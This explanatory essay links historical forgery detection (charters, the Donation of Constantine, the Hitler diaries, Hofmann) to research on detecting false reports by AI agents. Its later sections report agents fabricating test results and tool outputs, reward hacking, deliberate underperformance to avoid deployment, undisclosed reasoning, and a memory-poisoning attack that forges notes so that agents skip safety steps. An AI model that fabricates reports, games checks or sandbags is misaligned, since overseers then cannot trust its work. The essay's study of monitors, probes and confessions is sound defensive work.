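Forged charters were common in the Middle Ages. Some forgers invented rights, while others supplied missing paperwork for land their monastery had held for generations. People tended to trust a document because it was kept in a church or a public archive, so forgers put their forgeries there.

In 1675 the Jesuit scholar Daniel Papebroch questioned the authenticity of the oldest monastic charters, including some at the abbey of Saint-Denis that bore the names of early Frankish kings. He thought that the earlier a charter's supposed date, the less trust it deserved. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine monk, replied in *De re diplomatica* (1681). He agreed that some charters were false and that others contained later insertions, but he saw no reason to reject them all. Drawing on many years of archival work, he set out rules for comparing a doubtful charter with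 genuine ones from the same period and issuing office.

| Kind of feature | Feature | What the examiner compares |
|---|---|---|
| External | Material | Papyrus, parchment or paper, and how the scribe folded it |
| External | Script | Letter shapes and abbreviations |
| External | Seal | Its design and how it is attached |
| Internal | Formulas | Standard openings, closings and phrases, and in papal letters even the rhythm of the prose |
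| Internal | Dating | The system for counting years, such as the year of a king's reign |
| Internal | Titles | The style of the ruler and his officials |
| Internal | Witnesses | Whether they were alive and in office on that date |

Mabillon insisted on weighing all the features together, because a genuine charter can have one or two oddities. A later copy of a genuine charter, for example, has the wrong script and no seal, so only its internal features can support its authenticity.

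Barthélemy Germon, another Jesuit, asked how Mabillon knew that his models were genuine. If monks had forged the models too, a match would prove nothing. In the nineteenth century, Theodor von Sickel got around this problem by comparing charters that one ruler had granted to different recipients and that had survived in different archives. If the same hand appears in charters from two distant monasteries, the scribe probably worked for the ruler, since the monasteries are unlikely to have shared a forger. This argument depends both on the handwriting and on knowing that the charters were preserved separately.

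### Valla and the Donation of Constantine

The most famous content-based check predates Mabillon and concerns the Donation of Constantine. In this document, the emperor thanks Pope Sylvester for curing his leprosy and gives him and his successors Rome, Italy and the western provinces. At least ten popes cited it, and almost everyone accepted it from the ninth century to the fifteenth.

Lorenzo Valla, an Italian scholar of Latin, attacked it in 1440 in his *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine*, which Christopher Coleman translated into English in 1922. Nicholas of Cusa had made part of the case seven years earlier. Valla was not a neutral party, since he was secretary to King Alfonso of Naples, who was in conflict with the pope over Italian territory. But readers could check his arguments for themselves. The translation, which Project Gutenberg also hosts, includes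 these:

| What the Donation contains | Why it counts against the document |
|---|---|
| Constantinople is one of the four great church seats under Rome | The grant supposedly dates from within days of Constantine's baptism, and further on he announces that he will build the city. It had as yet no name and no bishop. |
| "Satraps" join the Senate in approving the grant | Satraps were Persian governors. Valla had never read of a Roman one. |
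| The new city will stand in the "province of Byzantia" | Byzantium was a town, not a province. |
| Constantine hands over his diadem, a crown of gold and gems | Valla held that a diadem was a band of cloth, and that gold and gems belonged to the crowns of later kings. |
| Constantine records that he laid the finished page on Saint Peter's body | A document cannot record what its author did with it after finishing it. |

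A reader can spot the contradiction over Constantinople without outside knowledge, and Valla quoted the proverb that liars need good memories. Spotting the error about satraps requires knowing when the word was used. It is almost inconceivable in a fourth-century Roman decree, but people in Rome used it for high officials in the mid-eighth century. The forger probably mistook a familiar title for an ancient one and had no easy way to check.

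Coleman's notes in the Project Gutenberg text show that Valla also overlooked good evidence. Valla mocked the forger for writing *seu*, "or", where the sense required "and", but *seu* often meant "and" in the eighth century, so the word helps to date the forgery. He also ridiculed a phrase about "firm patrons", which was typical of Pope Paul I, who reigned from 757 to 767. Coleman considers Paul's reign the most likely time of writing.

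Other objections were mistaken. Valla mocked Constantine for granting the pope attendants whose Latin title suggested harlots, but a better copy of the text has a word for guards. His objection about the diadem is also weak, since Constantine's later coins show him wearing a jewelled one. Valla also cited a forged letter from an earlier pope, Melchiades, as evidence against the Donation.

Besides examining the wording, Valla asked what should have followed if popes had ruled the West, such as new governors and coins in the popes' names. He owned many coins of Constantine and the later emperors, but nobody had seen a papal coin from those centuries. The historian Eutropius, who lived through part of the period, wrote that Rome first surrendered territory in a treaty with Persia, a generation after Constantine's death. Even if the forger's Latin had been perfect, the missing coins would still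 have counted against the document.

### The Hitler diaries

Between 1981 and 1983, the West German magazine *Stern* paid 9.3 million marks for some sixty volumes of diaries attributed to Adolf Hitler but forged by Konrad Kujau, a dealer in Nazi memorabilia. Kujau practised the old German script for a month, thinned modern ink with water, sprinkled tea on the pages and knocked the books against his desk to make them look old. He put the initials "FH" on one cover because he mistook a gothic F for an A. The diaries came with a story about the real crash, in April 1945, of an aeroplane carrying papers from Hitler's bunker.

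*Stern* asked handwriting examiners in Switzerland and the United States to compare a few pages with other samples attributed to Hitler, some of which Kujau had also forged. The examiners correctly concluded that the same person had written both, but that person was Kujau.

The British historian Hugh Trevor-Roper vouched for the Hitler diaries after seeing them in a bank vault. The quantity of material impressed him because it seemed far more than a forger would trouble to produce. He had also been wrongly told that tests had dated the paper to the right period. By the time *Stern* presented the diaries to the press in April 1983, he had begun to doubt them.

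Laboratory tests proved within two weeks that the diaries were forged. The paper contained a whitening agent and a binding contained polyester, neither of which manufacturers used until after the war. Historians also noticed that the diaries repeated mistakes from Max Domarus's collection of Hitler's speeches, which was published after Hitler's death.

### The Hofmann forgeries

Mark Hofmann, a document dealer in Salt Lake City, was a much more careful forger. In the early 1980s he sold hundreds of documents on the history of the Latter Day Saint movement. In the best known, the "salamander letter", an early follower describes the movement's founder, Joseph Smith, in terms of folk magic. Experts disagreed about whether it was genuine. Kenneth Rendell, a leading dealer in historical papers, found the ink, paper and postmark right for the period and saw no indication of forgery.

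Hofmann took blank paper from old books, mixed ink to old recipes and aged it with chemicals. He also chose his subjects well. In 1985 he offered for sale a forged copy of the "Oath of a Freeman", which a Massachusetts press had printed in 1639. The wording survives in other sources, but no original copy does, so examiners had no genuine example to compare with his. He planted another forgery with the same title in a New York bookshop and bought it back to get a receipt.

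In October 1985, as his schemes were collapsing, Hofmann killed two people with bombs. Detectives then had his documents re-examined, and under a microscope the examiners saw fine cracks in the ink, caused by artificial ageing. The cracks appeared on documents Hofmann had handled but not on comparable ones from other sources. Knowing who had sold each document therefore helped the examiners recognize the cracks as a sign of forgery.

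Hofmann pleaded guilty in 1987. Rendell revised his opinion of the salamander letter, pointing out that nothing had shown it to be genuine, even though nothing in it had indicated forgery.

### How often handwriting examiners are right

Famous cases don't show how reliable a method is in general. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022), funded by the FBI Laboratory, is the largest test for handwriting. In it, 86 practising examiners each made up to 100 comparisons over about ten months. For each one, they looked at scans of one questioned sample and up to five samples from a known writer, then chose one of five conclusions.

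The same person had written both samples in 44 of every 100 comparisons, but the examiners did not know this proportion. For the other 56, the researchers chose different writers with similar handwriting, including ten pairs of twins. Ten of every 100 comparisons were repeats, which the researchers left out of the main results.

| Examiner's conclusion | Same writer (2,863 responses) | Different writers (3,713 responses) | Likelihood ratio for "same writer" |
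|---|---|---|---|
| Same writer | 54.0% | 3.1% | about 17 |
| Probably the same writer | 34.3% | 4.8% | about 7 |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% | about 0.6 |
| Probably not the same writer | 2.1% | 47.8% | about 0.04 |
| Not the same writer | 1.1% | 29.6% | about 0.04 |

Each likelihood ratio in the last column is the first percentage divided by the second. A ratio of 17 is good evidence, but it may not settle a case. If twenty people are equally likely to have written a note, the odds against any one of them are 19 to 1, and a firm match raises the probability that this person wrote it to only about 47%.

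Eight examiners made more than half of the 114 false matches, while 44 examiners made none. The rate of false matches was 8.7% for twins and 2.5% for other pairs. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since examiners had rated most of their false matches as easy or very easy comparisons. Examiners with at least two years of formal training gave firm answers less often, but 95.2% of their firm matches were correct, compared with 89.6% for the rest.

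In some comparisons, examiners recognised the same writer more often when they had five known samples instead of one, or when the known and questioned samples contained the same text. A second opinion also helped. When one examiner made a false match, another who saw the same samples made the same firm mistake only 7.9% of the time.

In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (2022), psychologist Jeff Kukucka argued that the headline error rate of 3.1% should leave out cases where the examiner reached no conclusion, which raises it to 3.6%. He argued that it should also count "probably the same writer" as an error, which he said raises it to 8.2%. He added that second examiners in real casework often know the first one's answer. In *Reply to Kukucka* (2022), Hicklin and colleagues corrected his second figure to 9.3% but rejected a single error rate because examiners mean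 different things by "probably" and "definitely".

Both sides have a point, since a wrong "probably" may harm an innocent suspect, but a court that knows how much each conclusion is worth can give that conclusion less weight. Likelihood ratios avoid much of the dispute by treating each conclusion separately. Comparing results across studies is harder, and Crot and Marquis (2024) used fifteen different indicators to do so in *A comparative review of error rates in forensic handwriting examination*.

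None of these figures measures how well examiners detect a skilled forger. Hicklin and colleagues used samples of natural handwriting without signatures. As far as they knew, none of the writers had tried to disguise their own handwriting, whereas Kujau and Hofmann were imitating other people's.

### Text from a model trained on the genuine examples

These methods work best when the examiner has examples known to be genuine, the forger lacks knowledge, and the document has physical traces that are hard to fake. *Stern*'s examiners lacked such examples. Hofmann knew enough to satisfy several experts, but the ink revealed his forgeries.

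An agent's report is a string of characters with no ink to examine, and the sentence "all 48 tests passed" has the same characters whether it is true or false. Its reader is like a historian who has only a late copy of a charter. The computer may record when a file was created and by which account, but that record is only as trustworthy as the system that keeps it, and judging that system is a question of provenance.

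Unlike the forger of the Donation, a language model is also seldom held back by ignorance, because it can draw on its training text and the project's files. In the leap-year example, the agent had already seen real output from the same tests, so it only had to change the numbers to forge a second result.

An agent may still lack some knowledge, and it can then make the same kinds of mistake as a human forger. It may imitate the output of an old version of a test program after a newer version has changed the layout, much as the Donation's author gave Constantine satraps. If a project's instructions mention 48 tests but the project now has 51, an agent that invents a result from the instructions may report 48 passes, much as Kujau repeated Domarus's errors. But the agent can avoid such a mistake by reading one more file, which is far less work than running the tests.

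Trustworthy examples are the condition that AI agents' reports meet best. Logs can show which past reports are true, so Germon's objection to Mabillon does not arise. But handwriting examiners look for differences between writers, and the same model writes both the true reports and the false ones. Examples will therefore help only if the model writes differently when its report is false, which needs to be tested.

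A royal charter makes a grant, so proof that the king issued it is strong evidence that the grant took place. An agent's report only describes actions, and it is authentic even when it is false, because the agent wrote it. Authenticity matters more for material that the agent quotes, such as test output pasted into the report. This material is presented as coming from the test program, but a model can imitate its form exactly.

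With his question about the coins, Valla asked what else would exist if the grant had been real, which does not depend on the document's form. A developer can ask the same about the agent's claim that it ran the tests again after its last edit. If it had, the harness would have logged a second test run, but the log contains only one.

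## Can a false report be detected from its wording or by questioning the agent?

A developer who has no log can read the final report closely, ask another model to judge it, or question the agent. Psychologists have tested similar methods on people for decades. Most of those methods depend on how human liars behave, and a language model may behave differently.

### How people detect lies

People are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. In *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no special aids or training. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths, so a verdict of "truthful" has a likelihood ratio of 0.61 / 0.53, or about 1.15. If an agent completes 80% of its jobs and reports that it finished one, that verdict raises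 the probability that it did from 80% to about 82%.

Methods that score the wording of a statement do better. Criteria-Based Content Analysis looks for 19 features that its developers expected to find more often in true statements, such as spontaneous corrections and admitted gaps in memory. Reality Monitoring uses eight features drawn from research on memory. According to *Cues to deception*, both methods are up to 70% accurate.

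Examining a report's wording and questioning the agent both assume that someone who remembers an event describes it differently from someone who invents one. A language model produces true and false sentences by the same process, from whatever text is in its context. It can also include spontaneous corrections or admitted gaps in an invented account, because its training text contains many honest accounts that have them.

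The verifiability approach counts the details that an investigator could check. *Verbal Lie Detection*, a review of the field, lists such details as activities that a named person shared or witnessed, that a camera recorded, or that left a trace such as a receipt or a phone call. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* gives the example of a suspect who says she was on the number 25 bus during a burglary, which is easier to check than a claim that she was alone in her kitchen.

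This approach is based on the idea that liars want to give many details, because detail sounds honest, but fear that someone will check them. According to *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars*, they therefore pad their accounts with details that nobody can check. A meta-analysis of 28 comparisons found that truth tellers gave more checkable details than liars, but that liars did not give more uncheckable ones. The difference in checkable details is small. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, convert it to a detection accuracy of 59.7%. The difference grows when interviewers ask for details they can check, because truth tellers add more of them than liars do.

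An agent's false report may include details that are easy to check, which a human liar might leave out for fear of being caught. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that created two calendar events with a reservation number, flight numbers and the status "confirmed", then told the user that the flight booking was complete, although it had never verified the booking. In a small set of tests reported in *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts*, the model Qwen3 gave Apple's share price as $193.67 although it had no access to share prices. Under the verifiability approach, these details would count in the reports' favour because anyone could look them up.

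*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* observes that models act embarrassed when caught and then repeat what they did. It suggests that general deception may require keeping private information and successfully concealing it over time. An agent that starts each job without memory of the last has no long-running story to protect, so an investigator cannot wait for it to slip.

Software has not done much better than careful human scoring at detecting lies in text. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of such software and found an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements were lies. Large language models did no better than much simpler methods. They suggest that accuracy has a ceiling of 70–75%, but only 36 of the 289 reports they reviewed used statements whose truth could be fully verified, so these figures are uncertain.

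The software also performed poorly on unbalanced data. When 90% of the statements were of one kind, its accuracy averaged 83.6%, below the 90% it would have scored by always guessing the more common kind. False reports can be this rare in practice, making up about 6% of the total in the customer-service runs that Advani studied.

### What a judge model can learn from a report

A language model acting as judge can compare a report with what it learned in training and check whether the report's parts agree. It may find that a software function does not exist, that 46 passes and 3 failures do not add up to 48 tests, or that the report never addresses the request. But its training data does not show whether the agent ran the tests again after its last edit. If the report is consistent and could be true, the judge has to guess. Detectors of AI-written text do not help, because the agent writes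 both its true and its false reports.

Researchers usually score lie detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen truth. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to detect lies told by language models. The organisers supplied a simple judge that read the conversation. According to the research group EleutherAI, which led for most of the month, this judge scored 0.96 on one dataset and 0.56 on the other. EleutherAI's method had a small judge model answer the user's question before seeing the reply, list the reply's factual claims, and decide whether the reply was deceptive. This method scored 0.88 on the harder dataset.

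EleutherAI then tested where a judge's success comes from. It chose 60 trivia questions that a model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. Every question was paired with the same reply, in which the model apologised and said it did not know the answer. The reply was a lie for the first 60 questions and true for the rest. Three judges scored between 0.66 and 0.76, although the replies were identical. They seem to have relied on their own knowledge, since different models can often answer the same questions. Among only the questions that a judge could answer, or only those it could not, its score was indistinguishable from chance.

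This shortcut works for trivia because models learn from much the same text, but it doesn't work for the events of a particular run. At most, the judge may know that agents often fail at a certain kind of task, which is a reason to doubt every report on such tasks, true or false.

Training a detector on examples of lies helps mainly with lies of the same type. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings, including some where models hid an ability or changed a correct answer to please a user. After training, Google's Gemma models scored 0.95 on the types of lie they were trained on, up from 0.60, but only 0.70–0.75 on other types. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98–0.99 without this training. Many of these lies contradicted common knowledge or something else in the conversation,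 so a capable model had something to check them against.

Advani's tests are closer to checking an agent's final report. Five judge models read customer service conversations, under several sets of instructions, to separate false claims of success from real successes. The best score, 0.64, came from hiding the agent's last message. Giving the judges a full description of what the agent should have achieved did not produce a higher score. Confident language tended to mislead the judges. They readily marked a failed run as failed when the agent admitted failure, but often missed the failure when the agent claimed success.

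A much simpler program did better, scoring about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. It learned which words and word pairs were typical of closing messages after false successes. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on shop conversations, or the reverse, it scored between 0.66 and 0.70. It had apparently learned the vocabulary of false reports in one business, and that vocabulary may partly reflect the kinds of request that tend to go wrong there.

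| Detector | Easier test | Harder test | What made the second test harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest's simple judge (EleutherAI) | 0.96 | 0.56 | A different dataset |
| EleutherAI's judge | 0.97 | 0.88 | A different dataset |
| Trained Gemma models (Hopkins and colleagues) | 0.95 | 0.70–0.75 | New types of lie |
| Word-counting program (Advani) | 0.83–0.85 | 0.66–0.70 | A different line of business |

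None of the contest's lies resembled a report that misleads by omission. EleutherAI says such reports are harder to label and to detect because they may contain no false statement. More than a quarter of the incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench ended in reports of this kind.

A claim of success can mislead a judge model even when it can see the finished work. In *Don't Read the Log* (2026), a judge saw frames from failed video clips along with a record containing only the plan and a line reporting success. It accepted 72% of the clips, and a larger judge accepted 25%. One remedy is to show the judge the frames without the record.

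### Genuine and forged notes in the same words

Making a wording test stricter has a drawback. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, measured it in a setting where the agent itself reads the false account. Many agents keep notes and reread them before each step. In an attack called FARMA, someone with access to the notes adds an entry that falsely marks a safety step, such as validating a source, as complete. The agent reads the entry and skips the step.

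An existing filter, SENTINEL, scores notes for suspicious features such as certain phrases and claims of "300 prior runs". It stopped every forgery in the original style. Rahman and Kim then used forgeries in ordinary language, such as "Source X01 has been processed previously." These fooled GPT-4o in 98% of trials without SENTINEL and 100% with it. A language model that knew SENTINEL's list of features could write such notes on its first attempt.

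The SENTINEL filter also rejected genuine notes. The researchers tested three styles of genuine note, and the filter rejected the one that read like an audit log, so the agent lost a third of its legitimate opportunities to skip a step it had already done. In a second test, an agent built with the LangChain software lost half. The exact share depends on how a system words its notes. But in any system, a genuine record and a good forgery use the same words, so loosening the filter to accept more genuine records also admits more forgeries.

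Looking for unusual notes did not solve the problem, because genuine notes and reworded forgeries had nearly the same range of familiarity scores (0.111 to 0.286 for genuine notes and 0.100 to 0.294 for the forgeries). Signatures failed too. The attack came through a plug-in that had permission to write notes, so a valid signature showed only that the plug-in had written the note, not that the note was true.

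Rahman and Kim's solution ignores the wording. The trusted code that carries out safety steps also records each one in a separate ledger, which the attacker cannot write to. When the agent proposes to skip a step, the system:

1. checks that nobody has altered the ledger;
2. looks for a record of that step for the same subject, such as the same source;
3. allows the skip if it finds one, and otherwise carries out the step.

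The system makes tampering detectable by giving each record a code computed from its contents, the previous record's code and a secret key. If someone changes a record without the key, the codes no longer match. In 900 trials with reworded forgeries across three models, no attack succeeded, and the system never refused a skip that a real record supported.

The record has to match the subject, because a simplified version that checked only whether the step had ever run accepted a genuine record about a different source. Rahman and Kim acknowledge that their system lets an old record justify skipping a step indefinitely. The agent in the leap-year example could exploit this, since the log contains a real test run from before the last edit. The method also protects only the decisions that developers connect to the ledger.

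### Questioning the agent

The simplest way to question an agent is to ask whether its report is true. Hopkins and colleagues found that models detected lies better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" When the chat continued, models sometimes defended the original lie.

A wrong answer to such a question may be an honest mistake. In one of the settings, models chose the multiple-choice option marked with a star but explained their choice by the option's content. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may not have access to the real cause of its choice. Similarly, an agent may be unable to say which files it read if the harness has replaced that part of the run with a summary.

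Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested a less direct method at the UK's AI Security Institute. After a possible lie, they asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and used the probabilities of its answers to judge whether it had lied. The method averaged 85% accuracy on lies and truths from models following instructions to lie, but only 50%, the same as chance, on models trained to hide something. They also found that direct answers can be unreliable even when a model hasn't been trained to hide anything. An ordinary Llama model answered yes when asked if it had a hidden objective, and no when asked if it had a secret one.

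Asking for details is more useful, but only if someone checks them. The developer could ask how long the last test run took and which test ran slowest, then compare the answers with the test program's records. Without that comparison, the questions only give the agent a chance to make its account more convincing, as o3 did with its invented laptop. Interviewers ask people for details hoping that a liar will avoid checkable ones, whereas asking an agent works because it may supply them freely and get them wrong.

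An agent that still has its tools may also respond to questioning by running the tests. The developer then gets a real result, which is probably what they wanted, but the original report was still false. They could tell from the time of the run, which would be later than the report.

Repeating a question within one conversation shows little, because the agent can read its earlier answer. Researchers therefore ask the question in many separate conversations and measure how often the answers agree. Disagreement is a good reason for doubt, but agreement is weaker evidence because a model can make the same mistake every time. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues in which a consistency-based detector scored 0.88 on errors that varied between answers, but 0.46 on errors that recurred in all 15 answers.

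### Why copies of a model are weak witnesses

Detectives question suspects separately because each has their own memory of the event. If two people who could not have agreed on a story give the same unusual detail, the best explanation is often that it happened. Two copies of a model do not have separate memories of a run. A copy that has not seen the transcript can only guess what happened, and a copy that has seen it relies on the same text as the original agent, including any false statements in it.

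By Bayes' rule, a second witness adds much less evidence if it tends to repeat the first one's errors. The agent in the earlier example completes 80% of its jobs and admits only half of its failures, so its claim of success has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability of success to 89%. A second witness with the same error rate but independent errors would contribute another factor of 2, raising the probability to 94%. A copy that repeats nine out of ten of the first agent's false claims would contribute a factor of only 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, raising the probability to just 90%.

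Tests on exam questions suggest that shared errors are common. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 models, grouped in sets of 50 answers to the same question. On difficult science questions, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1 model's answers agreed in 77% of the sets. In 48% of those sets, the majority answer was wrong. Part of the agreement came from a preference for answer options listed in certain positions.

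The problem persists in newer models that reason before answering. Althoubi tested Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched on and off, keeping everything else about the model the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also made errors rarer, so majority voting did not become less useful overall.

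Using a different model to check the report helps less than one might expect, because different models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When both are wrong, two models guessing at random would choose the same wrong option a third of the time, but two closely related Meta models did so 97% of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did more accurate models.

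Shared guesses may be even more common in reports of actions than in exam answers. Most test runs succeed, so two copies that lack the result are likely to both guess that the tests passed.

Questioning agents separately can still expose a false report when they did different parts of the work. If one subagent says it gave another the list of unread files, and the second says it received no list, at least one of them is wrong.

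### Refuting a report and confirming it

A contradiction shows that something in a report is false, but a false report can also be consistent.

The OverclaimBench results of Smyth and colleagues fit this asymmetry. If no report on a complete review admitted a gap, then an admission proves that the review was incomplete, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the review was complete. The likelihood ratio is about 1.24, because 80% of the reports on incomplete reviews did not admit a gap either.

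Advani's word-counting program gives a less extreme result. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. A flag therefore multiplied the odds that a reported success was false by about 13, while the absence of a flag divided them by about 3.4. An unflagged report deserved more trust, but mostly because about 93% of the reported successes were real to begin with. Advani recommends the program only for choosing which runs people should examine. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdict in 20–25% of cases.

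A judge model may also reject a true report, for example because it mentions a software version released after the judge's training. The reader should look up a detail before treating it as impossible.

In a few cases, the content of a report can confirm a claim. If an agent reports the two factors of a large number, anyone can check them by multiplying, however they were found. A report can also be strong evidence for a reader who already knows part of the answer. In OverclaimBench, a report that describes a planted defect has a likelihood ratio of about 46 for the claim that the agent saw all the evidence for that defect. This check works only because the researchers knew where the defect was, and the description is little evidence that the agent read the other files.

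## Can the model's reasoning, confessions or internal states confirm a report?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers can also ask a model for an account, separate from its final report, of where it fell short, or measure the numbers it computes internally. In the leap-year example, any of these might reveal that the agent knew it had not rerun the tests. But each supports a report only if it would have looked different had the report been false.

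### Written reasoning

The reasoning a model writes before its answer, called its chain of thought, can expose a false report. For example, an agent might write there that it will skip the tests and report a pass. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model in training that often wrote "Let's hack" before cheating on coding tasks. A second model that read this reasoning along with the agent's actions caught far more cheating than one that read only the actions.

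Reasoning that contains no such remark is harder to interpret, because a model may leave out something that influenced it. Researchers measure this by asking multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that the user favours one option. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length was not evidence of full disclosure. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

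Young ran the same kind of test 41,832 times on 12 open-weight models, most of them newer. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Some models' silence about a hint is decent evidence that the hint didn't sway them, but for other models it is very weak evidence. If DeepSeek's newer model doesn't mention a hint, the odds that the hint swayed it fall by a factor of about 10, assuming that the model never claims to have used a hint it ignored. Under the same assumption, the odds for Seed fall by a factor of only 1.7.

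Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. An agent's final report is more like the answer, so this gap is a good reason to read the reasoning too. But these experiments tested whether models disclose why they chose an answer, not whether they overclaim about what they did.

The reasoning is also not independent of the report, because the same model writes both and usually still has the reasoning in its context when it writes the report. If the model wrongly concludes halfway through a run that the tests have passed, the report will probably repeat the mistake. A conflict between the two is therefore much more informative than agreement.

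### Sincere but wrong explanations

A model can also describe its own workings incorrectly without hiding anything. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computations as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

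Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own method of doing arithmetic. Nothing suggests that the model could have described that method correctly and chose not to, so its explanation was a mistake about itself and not a lie.

An agent has better evidence about its actions than about its internal computation. The harness puts the results of tool calls into the agent's context, so the agent can check there whether it ran the tests, but the context doesn't record how it added two numbers. The addition example therefore casts more doubt on an agent's account of why it chose a particular fix than on its list of commands.

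Some claims of work concern internal processes, such as checking a proof line by line. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have calculated the answer, but they found no sign of a calculation in its internal activity.

Models also predict their own behaviour poorly. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of what they would do in a described situation with what they did. The correlation was +0.04, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. Asking about AI assistants in general worked slightly better (+0.16). An agent's own estimate of how often it overclaims therefore can't replace measuring the rate.

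### Confessions rewarded for honesty alone

Ordinary training can reward a model for hiding a failure. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) tried to remove that incentive by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. In the leap-year example, an honest confession would list "run the tests after the last edit" as an instruction the agent had not followed.

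A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a task can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where people can turn themselves in and collect the reward.

They argue that honesty should earn more reward than lying even if the grader is easy to fool, because a model that can identify what it did wrong can point to the evidence. If the grader accepts false denials half the time, honesty still earns more on average as long as the grader accepts true admissions more than half the time.

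In one experiment that supports this, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and a weaker model that counted badly graded the letters. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the grader increasingly accepted them. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

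Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of its failures that it did not confess depends on how often it failed. That share would be about 9% if it failed in half of the cases and 44% if it failed in a tenth of them.

OpenAI found that nearly all the missed cases came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not noticed its mistake. This seriously limits the use of confessions to check agents' reports. The agent that wiped its own email setup, for example, might not have realized it had made a mistake.

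Another objection, from a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, is that a grader may reward a false statement that everything is fine, because the statement can be as hard to check as the work itself. This applies most to subtle errors, such as a flaw in a long proof. But a grader with the action log can easily check whether a test run followed the last edit.

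In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. Training made the model much more likely to say plainly that it had broken an instruction when it had misbehaved, but made little difference when it had behaved well. The exception was a test in which models answered badly on purpose because a high score would prevent their deployment. In that test, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why.

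Barak and colleagues also point out that a confession may cover only the questions developers thought to ask, whereas written reasoning can reveal problems nobody expected. In many of their tests on hints and similar influences, a monitor did worse when given the confession than when given the reasoning.

Later work has tried to separate the reporter from the agent. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model does its main work, so training the reporter cannot change how the agent behaves. But both methods still rely on a model's account of a run. They give the model a stronger incentive to be honest but no new information about what happened.

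### How a deception probe works

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights and b is a constant. A high score means that the activations resemble those from known deceptive examples. Researchers usually build a probe in four steps:

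1. They collect honest and deceptive examples, often by instructing a model to be truthful or to lie, and record its activations.
2. They choose the weights that best separate the two groups.
3. They run the probe on ordinary answers and set a threshold that, for instance, only 1% of them exceed.
4. They test it on honest and deceptive examples that they did not use in training.

The third step can go badly wrong. When Cooney and colleagues repeated a well-known 2025 experiment, they found an error in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive answers caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

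### Recent results and false alarms

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on agents' reports. The agents did simulated everyday tasks in email, shopping and payment apps, while the researchers introduced problems such as unreadable files or conflicting orders. One agent could not forward a return label, so it wrote a fake one and reported that it had sent the real label. A judge model identified misleading reports by comparing each report with the record of its run.

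For explicit false claims by Gemini models, the probe's AUROC was 0.979, which sounds excellent. How much it caught depended heavily on how many false alarms the researchers allowed:

| False alarms per honest turn | Runs with false claims that the probe caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

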